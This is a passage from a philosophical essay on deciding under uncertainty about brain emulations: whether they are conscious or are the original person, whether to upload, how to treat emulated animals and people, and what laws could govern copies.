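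MacAskill and colleagues call this problem fanaticism. They reply that it arises for factual doubt too, since there is some chance that going to church is the only way into an infinitely good heaven. They add that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. This is a fair defence of treating the two kinds of doubt alike, but it doesn't justify trusting the rule when tiny credences determine the result. The directors can check whether they do by leaving out every theory with a credence below, say, one in a thousand. Protection still has the lower expected loss, because the case for it rests on a credence of 0.3 and a loss of 100.

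Running more emulations does not by itself lower the threshold. If the company runs a million emulations instead of one, wrongful use does a million times as much harm, but needless protection also costs a million times as much if every emulation needs its own. The threshold falls only if protection becomes cheaper per emulation.

### Whether moral doubt should guide action

Weatherson (2014) argues in *Running Risks Morally* that this weighing of moral theories is a mistake. He compares two cooks. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha has read the biology and philosophy of eating meat and concluded, correctly in the example, that it is permissible, though she isn't certain. Weatherson thinks Carla would do wrong by using the bottle even if it turned out to be harmless, but Martha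 would do nothing wrong by eating a steak.

Weatherson's main reason is that Carla and Martha would act from different motives. Carla would put the bottle down because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner and, in the example, has no duty to do so. Her only motive for refusing the steak would be to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turned out to be. Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Smith in calling this motive a fetish. A good person rescues a drowning child for the child's sake, not in order to have done the right thing.

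In the factual version, the directors are like Carla. A director who hesitates because the emulations may be in pain is worried that somebody will be hurt, as Carla is, although her doubt is about metaphysics and Carla's is about what is in a bottle. Weatherson's argument therefore gives the director no reason to ignore the risk. In the moral version, the directors are more like Martha, and a 30% credence in the protective theory should not change what they do.

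This does not permit the directors to use the emulations. On Weatherson's view, people should do what is actually right, and sincere moral error is no excuse. He describes a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, and says the father should feel guilty when he understands his mistake. If the protective theory is true, the directors act wrongly by using the emulations, however confident they are. Weatherson also limits his argument to individuals, because legislators usually take moral risks whichever way they decide.

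MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of Charlie, who firmly believes that only pleasure makes a life good but gives some credence to the value of friendship and achievement. A machine offers him a slightly more pleasant life in which his friends and achievements would not be real. Even if Charlie is right about pleasure, it seems too risky for him to accept. His doubt is entirely about what is valuable, but it still seems to affect what he should do. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, also rejects Weatherson's distinction and uses cases like the doctor's three drugs to argue that factual and moral doubt differ only in appearance.

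The complaint about motives is also less convincing for emulations than for Martha. A director can feel concern for something that talks and remembers like Ruth while being unsure whether that concern is warranted. If she then protects the emulation, she is acting on that concern, not on an abstract wish to be moral. Weatherson is right that the mere possibility of wrongdoing should not settle a choice, but a substantial credence that an act is wrong may still count against it.

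### Birch's precautionary framework

The numerical rules are only as reliable as the estimates put into them. A vague credence often does no harm, because any range entirely above 4.8% leads to protection, but a range from 2% to 10% gives no clear answer. The losses are harder to estimate. If the loss from needless protection could be anywhere from 2 to 50, and the loss from wrongful use is 100, the threshold could be anywhere from 2% to 33%, a range that includes the directors' credence of 30%.

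Birch's framework in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) doesn't require a precise probability of sentience, which he defines as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Experts first judge whether a being is a *sentience candidate*. It qualifies only if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. A being that falls short, but might qualify after more research, may be an *investigation priority*.

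Anyone whose decisions could make a sentience candidate suffer must consider precautions, whatever they believe. Birch gives the example of a cook who doubts that crabs feel anything. If the cook boils one alive without looking at the evidence, and it suffers, his negligence caused the suffering. The underlying duty is to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, and Birch thinks every reasonable religious or ethical view can accept this duty. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people have not taken proportionate steps to prevent it.

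An informed and inclusive democratic process, such as a citizens' panel, ideally with at least 150 members, decides which precautions are proportionate. The panel applies what Birch calls the PARC tests, which ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. The panel defers to experts on the science but not on values, and the decision comes up for review when important new evidence appears.

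Birch sets a low bar for starting this process, and his opening case shows why. Kate Bainbridge was unresponsive for about five months after a brain illness, and her carers presumed she was unconscious. She later reported that she had been frightened and in pain during treatment, and that nobody had explained her feeding tube. Her testimony revealed the mistake, but an emulation's reports of pain could not settle whether it was conscious.

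Birch mentions emulations of animal brains as systems that might be sentient without being very intelligent. An emulation of Ruth would probably be a sentience candidate, since several serious theories imply that it is conscious, and knowledge of human pain would help a panel identify the risks. The directors could not simply use it as a tool, but they would not automatically have to protect it as a person. A panel might choose limited protection, or decide that no available precaution passed the tests.

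Because the framework requires evidence, it avoids maximin's conclusion about calculators. The panel must still compare the harm of wrongful use with the burden of needless protection, and it has no formula for doing so. The framework also sets only a minimum standard, which concerns suffering. A company could give Ruth's emulation a pleasant day of unpaid work and delete it painlessly each evening without causing gratuitous suffering, but anyone who thinks the emulation is a person would still object.

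### Choosing between the rules

The table shows what each approach supports when the directors' credence is 0.3.

| Approach | Factual version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Protect | Protect, if the costs share a scale |
| Favourite theory | Protect | Use |
| Bargaining | Protect | Compromise if possible; otherwise use is more likely |
| Maximin | Protect | Protect, if the costs share a scale |
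| Weatherson | Protect | Whatever is actually right |
| Birch | Take proportionate precautions | A public process weighs the competing values |

People can also be unsure which rule to follow. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* counts this doubt among the most serious worries about treating moral doubt like factual doubt. Calculating the expected value of following each rule would not help, because maximizing expected value is one of the rules in dispute. A further rule for choosing between rules would also be open to doubt.

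The directors can stop the regress wherever the rules agree. In the factual version, no rule lets them ignore the risk, so they can rule out using the emulations freely without deciding which rule is correct. A director who accepts the two costs and still wants to use the emulations has to argue that the doubt is purely moral and that a large difference in the stakes should not outweigh a credence of 0.7.

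## Whether a person should choose to be emulated

Unlike the company's directors, a person considering a destructive scan is choosing for herself, and the scan kills her if the emulation is unconscious or is someone new. Agar (2011) argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* that this risk makes it irrational to accept the scan. He calls the argument Searle's wager, after Searle's view that programs cannot think and Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

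### Searle's wager

Agar does not try to prove Searle right. He imagines someone who must bet either on Searle or on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to move their minds onto much faster hardware. The argument runs:

1. If Kurzweil is right, the emulation is conscious and is you. If Searle is right, it is not conscious.
2. If Searle is right, anyone who uploads dies, and anyone who refuses lives on.
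3. If Kurzweil is right, uploading brings a longer life and a far greater intellect. But people who refuse will also do well, because by then medicine will have cured most diseases and made lives very long.
4. Nobody can rule out that Searle is right.
5. So uploading risks a great loss for a small gain, and it is irrational.

Step 3 is the least secure. Agar takes it from the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who predicts a "longevity escape velocity", at which new treatments add years of life faster than people use them up. Agar also thinks a vast intellect is worth less than it seems. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, someone with a healthy body, centuries to live and a few implants already has most of what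 she wants. If her mind became millions of times more powerful, she might even stop caring about her children, and Agar suspects that parents would find this as chilling as being unable to protect them.

He claims that a credence of 20% in Searle's view, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational. That depends on step 3. Let the life of someone who refuses be worth 1, death 0 and a successful upload *u*. With a credence of 0.8 in Kurzweil's view, uploading has an expected value of 0.8*u*, which is more than 1 if *u* is above 1.25. A 20% credence in Searle's view therefore makes uploading irrational only if the uploaded life would be worth less than 1.25 times as much as the biological one.

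Agar adds that speed itself might be dangerous. The brain's fastest work, such as keeping the body balanced, is unconscious, so an emulation that thinks a million times faster might think too fast to be conscious. This worry is weaker, because balance is fast compared with other processes in the same brain, and speeding up the whole brain wouldn't change their relative speeds.

### Levy's reply and Agar's answer

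*Searle's Wager* (Levy 2011) replies to an earlier version of the argument in Agar's book *Humanity's End*. Agar wrote there that the probability of Searle's being right need only be above zero, and that "this is all that the Wager requires". Pascal could say something similar because he promised an infinite reward. Levy objects that when the stakes are finite, a rule against any action that might cause death forbids far too much to guide anyone. It would forbid crossing the road. According to the philosopher John Danaher's account of the exchange on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, it would also forbid the brain implants that Agar approves of, because Agar assumes that the brain has separable modules, and if he is wrong, replacing one could end consciousness altogether. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to cause death than Agar supposes, but he takes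 no position on whether it would be rational.

Agar's 2011 article repeats the sentence about a probability above zero, but then concedes that a tiny probability would not be enough, so the quality of Searle's arguments matters. Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) describes the fuller answer that Agar published in 2012. It rests on epistemic modesty, the idea that when people who know as much as you do and have no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Agar imagines an all-knowing being who offers you a small sum of money if your main philosophical beliefs are true and death if they are false. He would refuse the bet, even though he is fairly sure that everything is physical.

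Danaher complains that this bet only restates the wager. The bet also offers a much smaller prize than the wager does, so someone who won't stake her life on physicalism for a little money might still do so for another century and a half of life.

Levy was right about the principle, but his claim that the risk is low is harder to defend. The illustrative credences in C given F ran from 0.365 to 0.815, so even the highest left more than an 18% chance that C is false given F, before any doubt about identity. Agar's revised argument therefore depends mainly on how much a person would gain. Levy thinks that people who already have long lives and enhanced brains may value further enhancement far more than we do. Agar answers that they would be gambling on a form of existence so alien that it might erase their individuality. But an emulation need not be alien. The first emulation of Ruth would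 be much like her, and its main benefit to her could be more time.

### The survival calculation

Suppose a working emulation of Ruth would run for 200 years, each as good for her as a biological year. Her credence that it would be conscious is 0.635, as in the earlier illustration, and her credence that a conscious emulation would be her is 0.5. Her credence that she would survive is then

*s* = 0.635 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

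Agar's two possibilities leave out an emulation that is conscious but is somebody else. Including it makes the wager stronger, since Ruth's chance of death is now 68% instead of his 20%. She can still expect 0.32 × 200, or about 64 years. If she has *L* biological years left, uploading gives her more expected years than refusing when

*s* > *L* / 200.

The table shows the credence she needs. The last two columns change one assumption each.

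| Biological years left | Every year counts equally | Later years count for less | 10% risk of a bad existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 40 years | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 150 years | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With a credence of 0.32 that she would survive uploading, Ruth should upload if she has 40 years left to live and refuse if she has 150. A dying patient gives up almost nothing, so her credence only needs to be high enough to justify the price and the risk of a bad existence. If the price is worth as much to her as a year of life, the minimum credence rises from 0.0004 to about 0.005. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill.

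Agar expects few candidates to be in that position, because he thinks longevity escape velocity will come before uploading. Danaher finds this puzzling. Someone deciding whether to upload will know which treatments exist, so earlier forecasts of which would come first make no difference to her. Agar's reason for expecting this order is also doubtful. He says that uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain, but a team could probably build an emulation without one.

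The formula assumes that Ruth must choose now or never. If she can live her remaining 40 years and then be scanned, she can expect 40 + 64 = 104 years instead of 64. Waiting is risky because an accident or dementia could destroy her brain before the scan. But if she would live the 40 years either way, she should still wait unless the chance of missing the scan is above roughly 60%. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in survival should tolerate a risk of only about 20%, because she has more to lose by missing the scan. So for healthy people, the wager supports postponing a scan more than refusing one.

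### Risk aversion and mistreatment

People often prefer a safe option to a gamble with a higher average. One reason is that the hundredth extra year may be worth less to Ruth than the first. The third column of the table uses the square root of the number of years as their value. With 40 years left, Ruth then needs a credence of about 0.45, so 0.32 is no longer enough. Risk aversion hardly affects the dying patient, whose safe option is only a month of life.

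Michael Hauskeller objects that refusing emulation is not a safe choice, because a biological life ends in death anyway. The objection is fair for people with ordinary lifespans, but dying now is still different from dying in 40 years. (Hauskeller's review of Agar's book is mentioned in a LessWrong thread also titled *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*.)

The possibility of mistreatment does matter to the dying. Whoever controls the computer controls everything an emulation feels, and may be able to keep it from ending its own life. In the last column, an emulation that is Ruth has a 10% chance of 200 bad years, each as bad as a good year is good. The good and bad years then average out to 160 good ones, so the credences she needs rise by a quarter. If the bad existence would be ten times as bad, the average is

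0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −20,

and nobody should upload, not even someone who will die tomorrow and is certain of surviving as an emulation. In that case the risk has to be below one in eleven. The same *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* thread passes on a warning from the writer Gwern that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture it for ages. With harms that large, even tiny probabilities would decide the matter, as they did for the directors. An emulation that could reliably switch itself off would face a much smaller possible loss.

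If Ruth becomes more confident that she would survive as the emulation, she has more to gain from a good future and more to lose from a bad one, so her confidence can't justify a choice whose average outcome is bad. Emulation could also harm someone else. Under her credences, a conscious emulation is as likely to be another person as to be her, and that person could suffer just as much.

### Brain preservation

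Nobody can be emulated today, but people can arrange to have their brains preserved. Because preservation starts only after legal death, they give up money and some control over their last days but don't shorten their biological lives. Some would like it to start earlier, before illness damages the brain. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* doubts whether such a low chance of revival can justify ending a life early. Judged only by expected years of life, giving up a month would be worthwhile if it raised the overall chance of survival by 0.0004, and giving up five years would be worthwhile if it raised that chance by 0.025. Nobody can estimate such differences reliably, which is a good reason to be wary of giving up years.

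For a preserved brain, the 0.32 covers only the last steps. The brain must also keep the necessary information, and neuroscientists disagreed widely about whether even a perfect procedure would preserve any long-term memories. A team has to arrive in time, the storage has to last for decades or centuries, and someone has to develop emulation and choose to use it on this person. If a person gives all of that together a credence of 0.1, her overall credence falls to about 0.03, or six expected years. These steps depend on one another. Evidence that preserved brains keep their memories would probably attract money for better teams and safer storage, so the estimate for each step should assume that the earlier ones succeeded.

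People who preserve their brains also cannot know what the world will be like when they might wake, whereas a dying patient offered an upload could at least ask who would run the computer.

### What biostasis practitioners expect

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, asked people who work on preservation what they expect. They recruited respondents through their own networks and from the speakers at a biostasis conference, and let invitees forward the questionnaire to others. Between April and June 2025 they invited 46 people and received 22 responses. Most respondents did research, and 73% had been involved in the field for more than five years. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that such people are probably more optimistic than other scientists, partly because some have a financial interest.

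Survey respondents estimated the probability that each of three methods could someday, as a purely technical matter, revive "any people" preserved by 2025. The mean estimates were 62% for whole brain emulation, 53% for molecular nanotechnology (repairing or rebuilding the body with machines that handle single molecules), and 23% for conventional cell repair. Someone who doubts that an emulation would be her may still have a reason to preserve her brain, since another method might revive her. Most respondents also thought that molecular nanotechnology, if it ever exists, could work on chemically fixed brains as well as frozen ones.

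Another question was whether an emulation made under the best conditions would be a genuine revival of the respondent, with continuity of experience. Of the 22 respondents, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five leaned towards no or firmly expected that it would not be, and one was unsure.

Multiplying 62% by 73% gives 45%, but for several reasons this product is not a practitioner's estimate of the chance of surviving through emulation.

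The 73%, like the neuroscientists' 22%, is a share of people, not a probability. The questionnaire could yield the same share from groups with different average credences. If the sixteen who expected revival each had a credence of 0.6 in it and the other six 0.1, the average would be 0.46. If the sixteen had 0.95 and the six 0.4, it would be 0.8.

The 62% also concerns reviving "any people", so a method that could revive one very well-preserved patient would count as a success, even if it failed for everyone whose team arrived late. Respondents thought that distance from a team and poor execution were among the most likely causes of failure. For this question, they also had to assume that technology had advanced as far as it could, and that the organisations had survived with their patients still in storage.

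The two answers may also overlap. A respondent who thinks an emulation is only a copy could give a low probability that emulation will "revive" anyone, and multiplying the two answers would then count the same doubt twice. Another respondent might treat the first question as purely one of engineering. The survey does show that some people who work on preservation do not expect emulation to save them.

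### Hayworth's charge and Schneider's caution

In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth argues that refusing emulation is the greater mistake. He tells of a man with a swelling in a brain artery that is about to burst. A surgeon offers an operation that would cool him to 10°C and stop his circulation for an hour, which would also stop all signalling between his neurons. The man has read that the self emerges from brain activity, so he concludes that he could not survive the pause. He refuses and dies a week later. When the operation becomes routine, his son says that bad philosophy killed him.

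Hayworth thinks our grandchildren will say the same of us. In his view, people reject uploading because they identify with the self that seems to be present at each moment. He calls this self a useful illusion that evolution gave us. He thinks a person should instead identify with the memories, skills and habits that the brain has built up over a lifetime, all of which a scan could copy. Most of these are stored in the brain's connections.

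The story has the same limit as Wiley's example of chilled patients, who woke with the brains they had before. Hayworth also predicts that by 2110 nobody will worry about whether an upload is "really me", but like Chalmers's similar prediction, this is only about what people will believe. Still, whatever the right theory of the self, the man in the story was wrong to give the operation "essentially zero chance" based on some popular articles, when he was about to die and it would have cost his family a few thousand dollars.

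Susan Schneider, who proposed the chip test, advises people to be humble about metaphysics. She argues that if nobody knows whether silicon can support consciousness or whether a person can survive a change of substrate, people should hesitate before replacing the parts of the brain on which consciousness may depend. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, a writer and broadcaster, calls uploading a pipe dream, though he admits he is not confident. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Not All Theories of Consciousness Are Created Equal*, Cerullo points out that Kuhn himself judged most of the nine theories he lists to be favourable to conscious uploads. Cerullo thinks an upload would almost certainly be conscious, but sees more room for doubt about whether it would be the same person.

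Schneider's advice and Hayworth's conflict less than they seem to. A humble person should reject the man's near-certainty that he would die and equally reject certainty that an upload would survive. Uncertainty gives a healthy woman with decades to live a reason to wait, but it gives a patient with a week left a reason to accept a small chance of survival, provided she does not expect a terrible existence afterwards. Schneider and Hayworth disagree about the healthy woman only if waiting is risky, and then whether she should wait depends on her value of *s*.

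### Keeping the original alive

Ruth would risk no biological years with a scan that left her brain intact. If Searle is right, she would merely own a useless program. But she may also gain less from such a scan. On Nozick's theory, for example, Ruth is the woman in the hospital, not the emulation, so she dies when that woman dies. Ruth herself gains an emulated life while her brain survives only if a person can continue as two, as Cerullo thinks. If her credence in this is 0.2, *s* falls to 0.635 × 0.2, or about 0.13. That still adds 25 expected years to her biological ones.

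She could also store the scan and start it only after her death. This would give her a backup if an accident killed her while she waited, and on Nozick's theory the emulation would not compete with a living Ruth. The emulation would lack every memory she formed after the scan, so she would need to repeat the scan from time to time.

Agar opposes copies for a different reason. He sees little chance of a stable agreement between biological people and emulations whose powers keep growing. An emulation that stayed at Ruth's level would avoid that problem but raise others as soon as it started. If it is conscious, it will remember agreeing to the scan and may have expected to go home to Ruth's daughter. Ruth would have signed the consent form, but the emulation would bear the risk of mistreatment.

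## How to treat emulations and run the experiments

Unlike Ruth, a mouse cannot weigh the risk of mistreatment before signing a consent form, and laboratories will probably emulate mice long before they emulate people. For such cases, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed the principle that people should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, it follows that mistreating a virtual animal would be just as wrong as mistreating a real one. A researcher can follow the principle while thinking that the emulated mouse probably feels nothing, because the principle concerns only how to act.

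### Emulated animals

In an interview on MacSurfer, Sandberg imagines pinching a laboratory rat's tail, which animal research regulations strictly control. He then imagines reaching for a simulated rat with virtual reality gloves. Under his principle, pinching either rat's tail needs the same justification.

Existing rules may not cover emulated animals. According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods in the United Kingdom require licences for the project, the researcher and the establishment. An emulated mouse is not a living vertebrate in the ordinary sense, so a laboratory might not need any of these licences to run a painful experiment on one. British researchers must also follow the "Three Rs": replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures so that they hurt less. An emulation would normally count as a replacement,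 but Sandberg's principle implies that researchers should apply the other two Rs to emulations too.

Refinement could be easier in software. Sandberg has suggested virtual painkillers, which could block particular signals without a drug's side effects. Blocking pain may still change the results, and it would defeat the purpose of an experiment about pain. Such an experiment would be as hard to justify on an emulation as on a live mouse.

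Limiting the number of runs would often cost little. An emulation that starts from the same saved state, with the same inputs and random numbers, does exactly the same thing again. A second run would teach researchers nothing, but if identical runs contain separate experiences, it would repeat any pain. They should therefore record everything the first time. To test a drug, they could start one mouse twice from the same state and give it the drug in only one run. If σ² is the variance of each result and ρ is the correlation between the two, the variance of their difference is

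2σ²(1 − ρ).

ρ is 0 for two unrelated mice. If it is 0.9, researchers need only a tenth as many pairs for the same precision. They still have to emulate different mice, because a thousand runs of one mouse show only how that mouse responds.

A saved state does nothing while it sits on a disk, but if researchers saved it during a painful procedure, the pain resumes whenever somebody loads it. They should save the emulated mouse's state before the procedure, label any states saved later, and control who can load them.

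Sandberg's principle is stricter than a calculation of expected suffering. Suppose a laboratory replaces a hundred painful experiments on live mice with a hundred on emulated mice, and its credence that the emulated mice feel pain is 0.6. The expected number of suffering mice falls from 100 to 60, but the principle requires the laboratory to act as if it were still 100. This seems right for deciding whether an experiment is acceptable at all, since discounting pain because it is uncertain could excuse cruelty that nobody would permit on a live animal. When choosing between a live mouse and an emulated one, however, the laboratory should apply the discount, because the live mouse's pain is much more certain.

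For insects, the principle requires little, because laboratories face few restrictions on what they do to live ones. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) nevertheless recommends using insect emulations to develop ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a human. This is good advice, although the paper bases it partly on a misreading of integrated information theory, which does not imply that equivalent information processing produces the same experience regardless of the hardware.

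### Damaged human emulations

Early human emulations may not work properly. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, an imagined emulation named Emma starts as an average of thousands of volunteers' brains. Her builders adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and for about another million before she can think coherently. The story illustrates a problem with functional tests, which is that engineers can find many faults only by running the model, and the running model may be suffering from them. It is not a forecast of how a typical emulation would be treated.

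Arguments that Ruth's emulation would be conscious rely on it having the same organisation as her brain. A damaged emulation has a different organisation, so it might feel nothing. It might also feel pain that it cannot report, and that pain would be equally bad whether or not the emulation is Ruth.

Engineers can lower the risk without settling either question. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, urged researchers to experiment on simpler brains first. Engineers could then test parts of a human model separately, begin with short runs, and set each run to stop automatically if they detect activity that accompanies severe pain in people. Linssen and Koene call for legal and ethical standards of fidelity that include a minimum set of tests.

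If a damaged emulation wakes, its makers may have to look after it. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg treats an emulated person's pain as being as serious as anyone else's. He also worries that if it is wrong to withdraw life support from a comparable human patient, it is wrong to switch off the emulation. Laboratories could end up with many expensive "patients" and no realistic hope of curing them. Storing them would stop any pain and allow a later repair. But a repair that replaced most of Ruth's missing memories with typical values might create a different, healthy person instead of curing Ruth.

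### Consent for a successor

If the emulation will be Ruth, her consent to the scan resembles a patient's consent to surgery. If it will be somebody else, her decision is more like deciding to have a child, and a parent cannot agree to a lifetime of unpaid work on a child's behalf. The emulation will at first share the values that led Ruth to sign the form, so it will probably agree with her decision, but may come to regret it.

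A laboratory can treat Ruth's consent as necessary but not sufficient. She can authorise the scan and the first start, and the emulation can make later decisions once it understands them. The emulation needs a way to refuse that its operators cannot override, such as a pause that only an independent guardian can lift. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. That seems right, because even kind operators may sell their company or lose control of its computers.

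A damaged emulation may be unable to make decisions. Ruth could leave instructions for this, as people do in case they lose mental capacity. If the emulation is Ruth, her instructions have the authority they would have for her own care. If it is someone else, its guardian should act in its interests. Both approaches support pausing the emulation if it is in severe pain that nobody can relieve. Emma's case is harder because none of the thousands of volunteers has a good claim to be her, so nobody can consent in advance as Emma.

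### Pausing, deleting, resetting and restoring

| Action | What would decide how bad it is | What people can do without knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Whether the emulation is conscious when running, and whether anyone will restart it | Agree on a restart date and appoint a guardian |
| Delete the last copy | Whether it is conscious and has a future worth living | Save it instead |
| Delete one of several copies | Whether surviving memories are enough, or each branch is a separate person | Save the branch before stopping it |
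| Reset to an earlier state | The same, and what happened since that state | Keep the later state and a record of the resets |
| Restore from a backup | Whether the restored emulation is the one that was lost | Agree beforehand when to restore |

A paused emulation would notice no gap when it restarted, but it could still lose something. Ruth's daughter, for example, might have grown up in the meantime. If no restart date were set, operators could use a pause to get rid of an emulation while denying they had deleted it. BioEdge raises the question of whether emulations could demand a right to run from time to time.

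In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson says that deleting an emulated human brain deserves the same revulsion as killing if no other copy exists. A backup makes deletion less serious, but how much less depends on the backup's age. If what matters is that the person's memories and character survive, deleting an emulation an hour after its last backup resembles an hour of amnesia. But if each branch that runs on from a backup is a separate person, deleting it kills someone. McKenzie and colleagues report that people who base identity mainly on memory may accept deleting branches if the memories persist. Even they would have to count the loss of ten years of memories if the branch had run for ten years since the backup.

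Saving a branch before stopping it avoids most of this problem. A stored emulation needs no processors, so storing it should cost much less than running it. An emulation may still prefer deletion, since anyone who steals the file could run it. That risk is a good reason to respect an emulation's considered request for deletion, but not to let the operator decide whether to delete it.

To reset an emulation, operators stop its present state and start an older one. This removes the memory of a painful day, but the pain still happened. It also removes the only witness. Resets can even make consent meaningless. Suppose an emulation has a 10% chance of agreeing to a job each time, because of random noise and changes in how the operators ask. If they reset it after each refusal, the chance that it agrees at least once in 20 attempts is

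1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

An outside inspector therefore needs a record of every attempt that the operators cannot alter.

### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He reasons that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, and that conscious machines could increase it enormously and irreversibly. Without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, nobody can calculate that risk. He wants researchers to study artificial suffering during the ban, which could end early or be extended depending on the results.

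Metzinger lists four conditions he considers necessary for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and have states that it wants to end. It must also be unable to experience those states as mere representations and so distance itself from them. If he is right, preventing any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. A faithful emulation of Ruth would reproduce whatever her brain does to meet the last three, so the remaining doubt would be about whether it was conscious. Engineers might remove the emulation's capacity for distress, but it would then be much less like Ruth.

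*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's case rests on a category error, attributing to one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have. If the objection is that only living things can suffer, it assumes the answer to one of the main disputes about emulations. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in that view still has a serious risk to consider.

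The better objection starts from Metzinger's own concern for total suffering, which includes the suffering of laboratory animals. Suppose emulated mice could replace 1,000 live ones in painful experiments, and our credence that the emulated mice suffer is 0.6. If each run is as painful as a live experiment, expected suffering falls unless researchers make more than about 1,667 runs (1,000/0.6). Metzinger could fairly answer that runs may become so cheap that laboratories make millions. Regulators could then cap the number of runs at the number of live experiments replaced. If each run was no longer and no more painful than the experiment it replaced, total suffering could not rise even if every emulated mouse was conscious.

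The ban might not delay such replacements by much, because the median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey thought a mouse emulation unlikely before 2050 anyway. But the ban would stop some of the trial runs needed to build one after 2050, and powerful AI could make emulation possible sooner. For animals, limiting the number of runs and requiring pain relief and outside review seems better than a complete ban, if somebody can enforce these rules. The case for a ban is stronger for human emulations, because they would not replace a comparable number of painful experiments on people.

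### Schwitzgebel's dilemma

Schwitzgebel describes a dilemma about AI systems that may or may not be persons. If people deny them full rights, they may be treating persons as property, but granting those rights may sacrifice human interests for things that have none.

Suppose a technician in a burning building can rescue either a colleague or a computer running six emulations. If the emulations have equal rights and exist nowhere else, six lives seem to outweigh one. But if they are unconscious, rescuing the computer would mean letting a person die to save software. Counting each emulation as 0.3 of a person may give the best result on average, but if emulations are either full persons or not persons at all, that value is certainly wrong. Partial rights would fit better if consciousness comes in degrees, but *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Birch's book and two others,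 lists whether it does among the many things nobody knows.

Backups in another building would let the technician rescue the colleague and restore the emulations, though the emulations would lose what they had experienced since the last save. Backups would not resolve the dilemma when an emulation's rights conflict directly with other people's, such as when it claims a vote or an expensive share of a hospital's computers.

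Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them explains it. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. We can't use the argument to tell whether Ruth's emulation is conscious, but if it is conscious in the way she was, the argument applies easily, because being made of silicon is a poor reason to ignore its pain.

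Their design advice is to avoid creating AIs whose moral status is unclear, and to make AIs that people react to in ways that fit their real status. A faithful human emulation could hardly meet the first requirement while theories of consciousness remain in dispute, so following it would mean not running one. The second is useful even for emulated animals. Researchers who see an emulated mouse only as numbers on a screen may feel too little concern for it, so a laboratory could show its posture and play its cries. A company should not give Ruth's emulation a flat, mechanical voice to make users care less about its complaints.

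### Law when one person becomes several

Some legislators have begun to legislate on AI personhood without waiting for agreement about consciousness. A 2024 Utah law bars the state's government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or owning property. An emulation is software that reproduces human thinking, so such a law could well cover it even if the legislators had chatbots in mind. Declaring Ruth's emulation nonsentient would settle its legal position, but it might still feel pain.

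Official guidance can also omit artificial suffering. Metzinger, who worked on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, says the group deliberately removed the topic from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought discussing long-term risks would hurt their marketing.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *The stakes of AI moral status* claims that US law has no objective test for personhood and often treats it as a bundle of rights and duties. The comment is not legal authority, but the idea is useful because it lets some rights be granted without others. Companies, for example, can own property and sue but cannot vote. Legislators could likewise let an emulation hold money and challenge mistreatment in court before deciding whether it is a full person.

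If Ruth dies in a destructive scan, her marriage would end, and ordinary inheritance rules would pass her house to her heirs and use her estate to pay her debts. If she survives, she keeps her house, her debts and her marriage. Either way, her emulations start with nothing unless the law changes or she provides for them.

Lawmakers could divide property among emulations by borrowing a rule from inheritance law under which each branch of a family receives a fixed share. Suppose Ruth leaves $600,000 to two emulations, and one later makes two copies of itself. Those three would divide their branch's $300,000, and the other emulation would keep its $300,000. If all four shared equally, the emulation that copied itself would have raised its branch's total to $450,000 and reduced the other's share to $150,000.

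Debts need a different rule, because if each successor owed only a share, Ruth could create several penniless copies and leave most of the debt with them. Making every successor liable for the whole amount, while letting the creditor collect it only once, would remove the incentive to do this.

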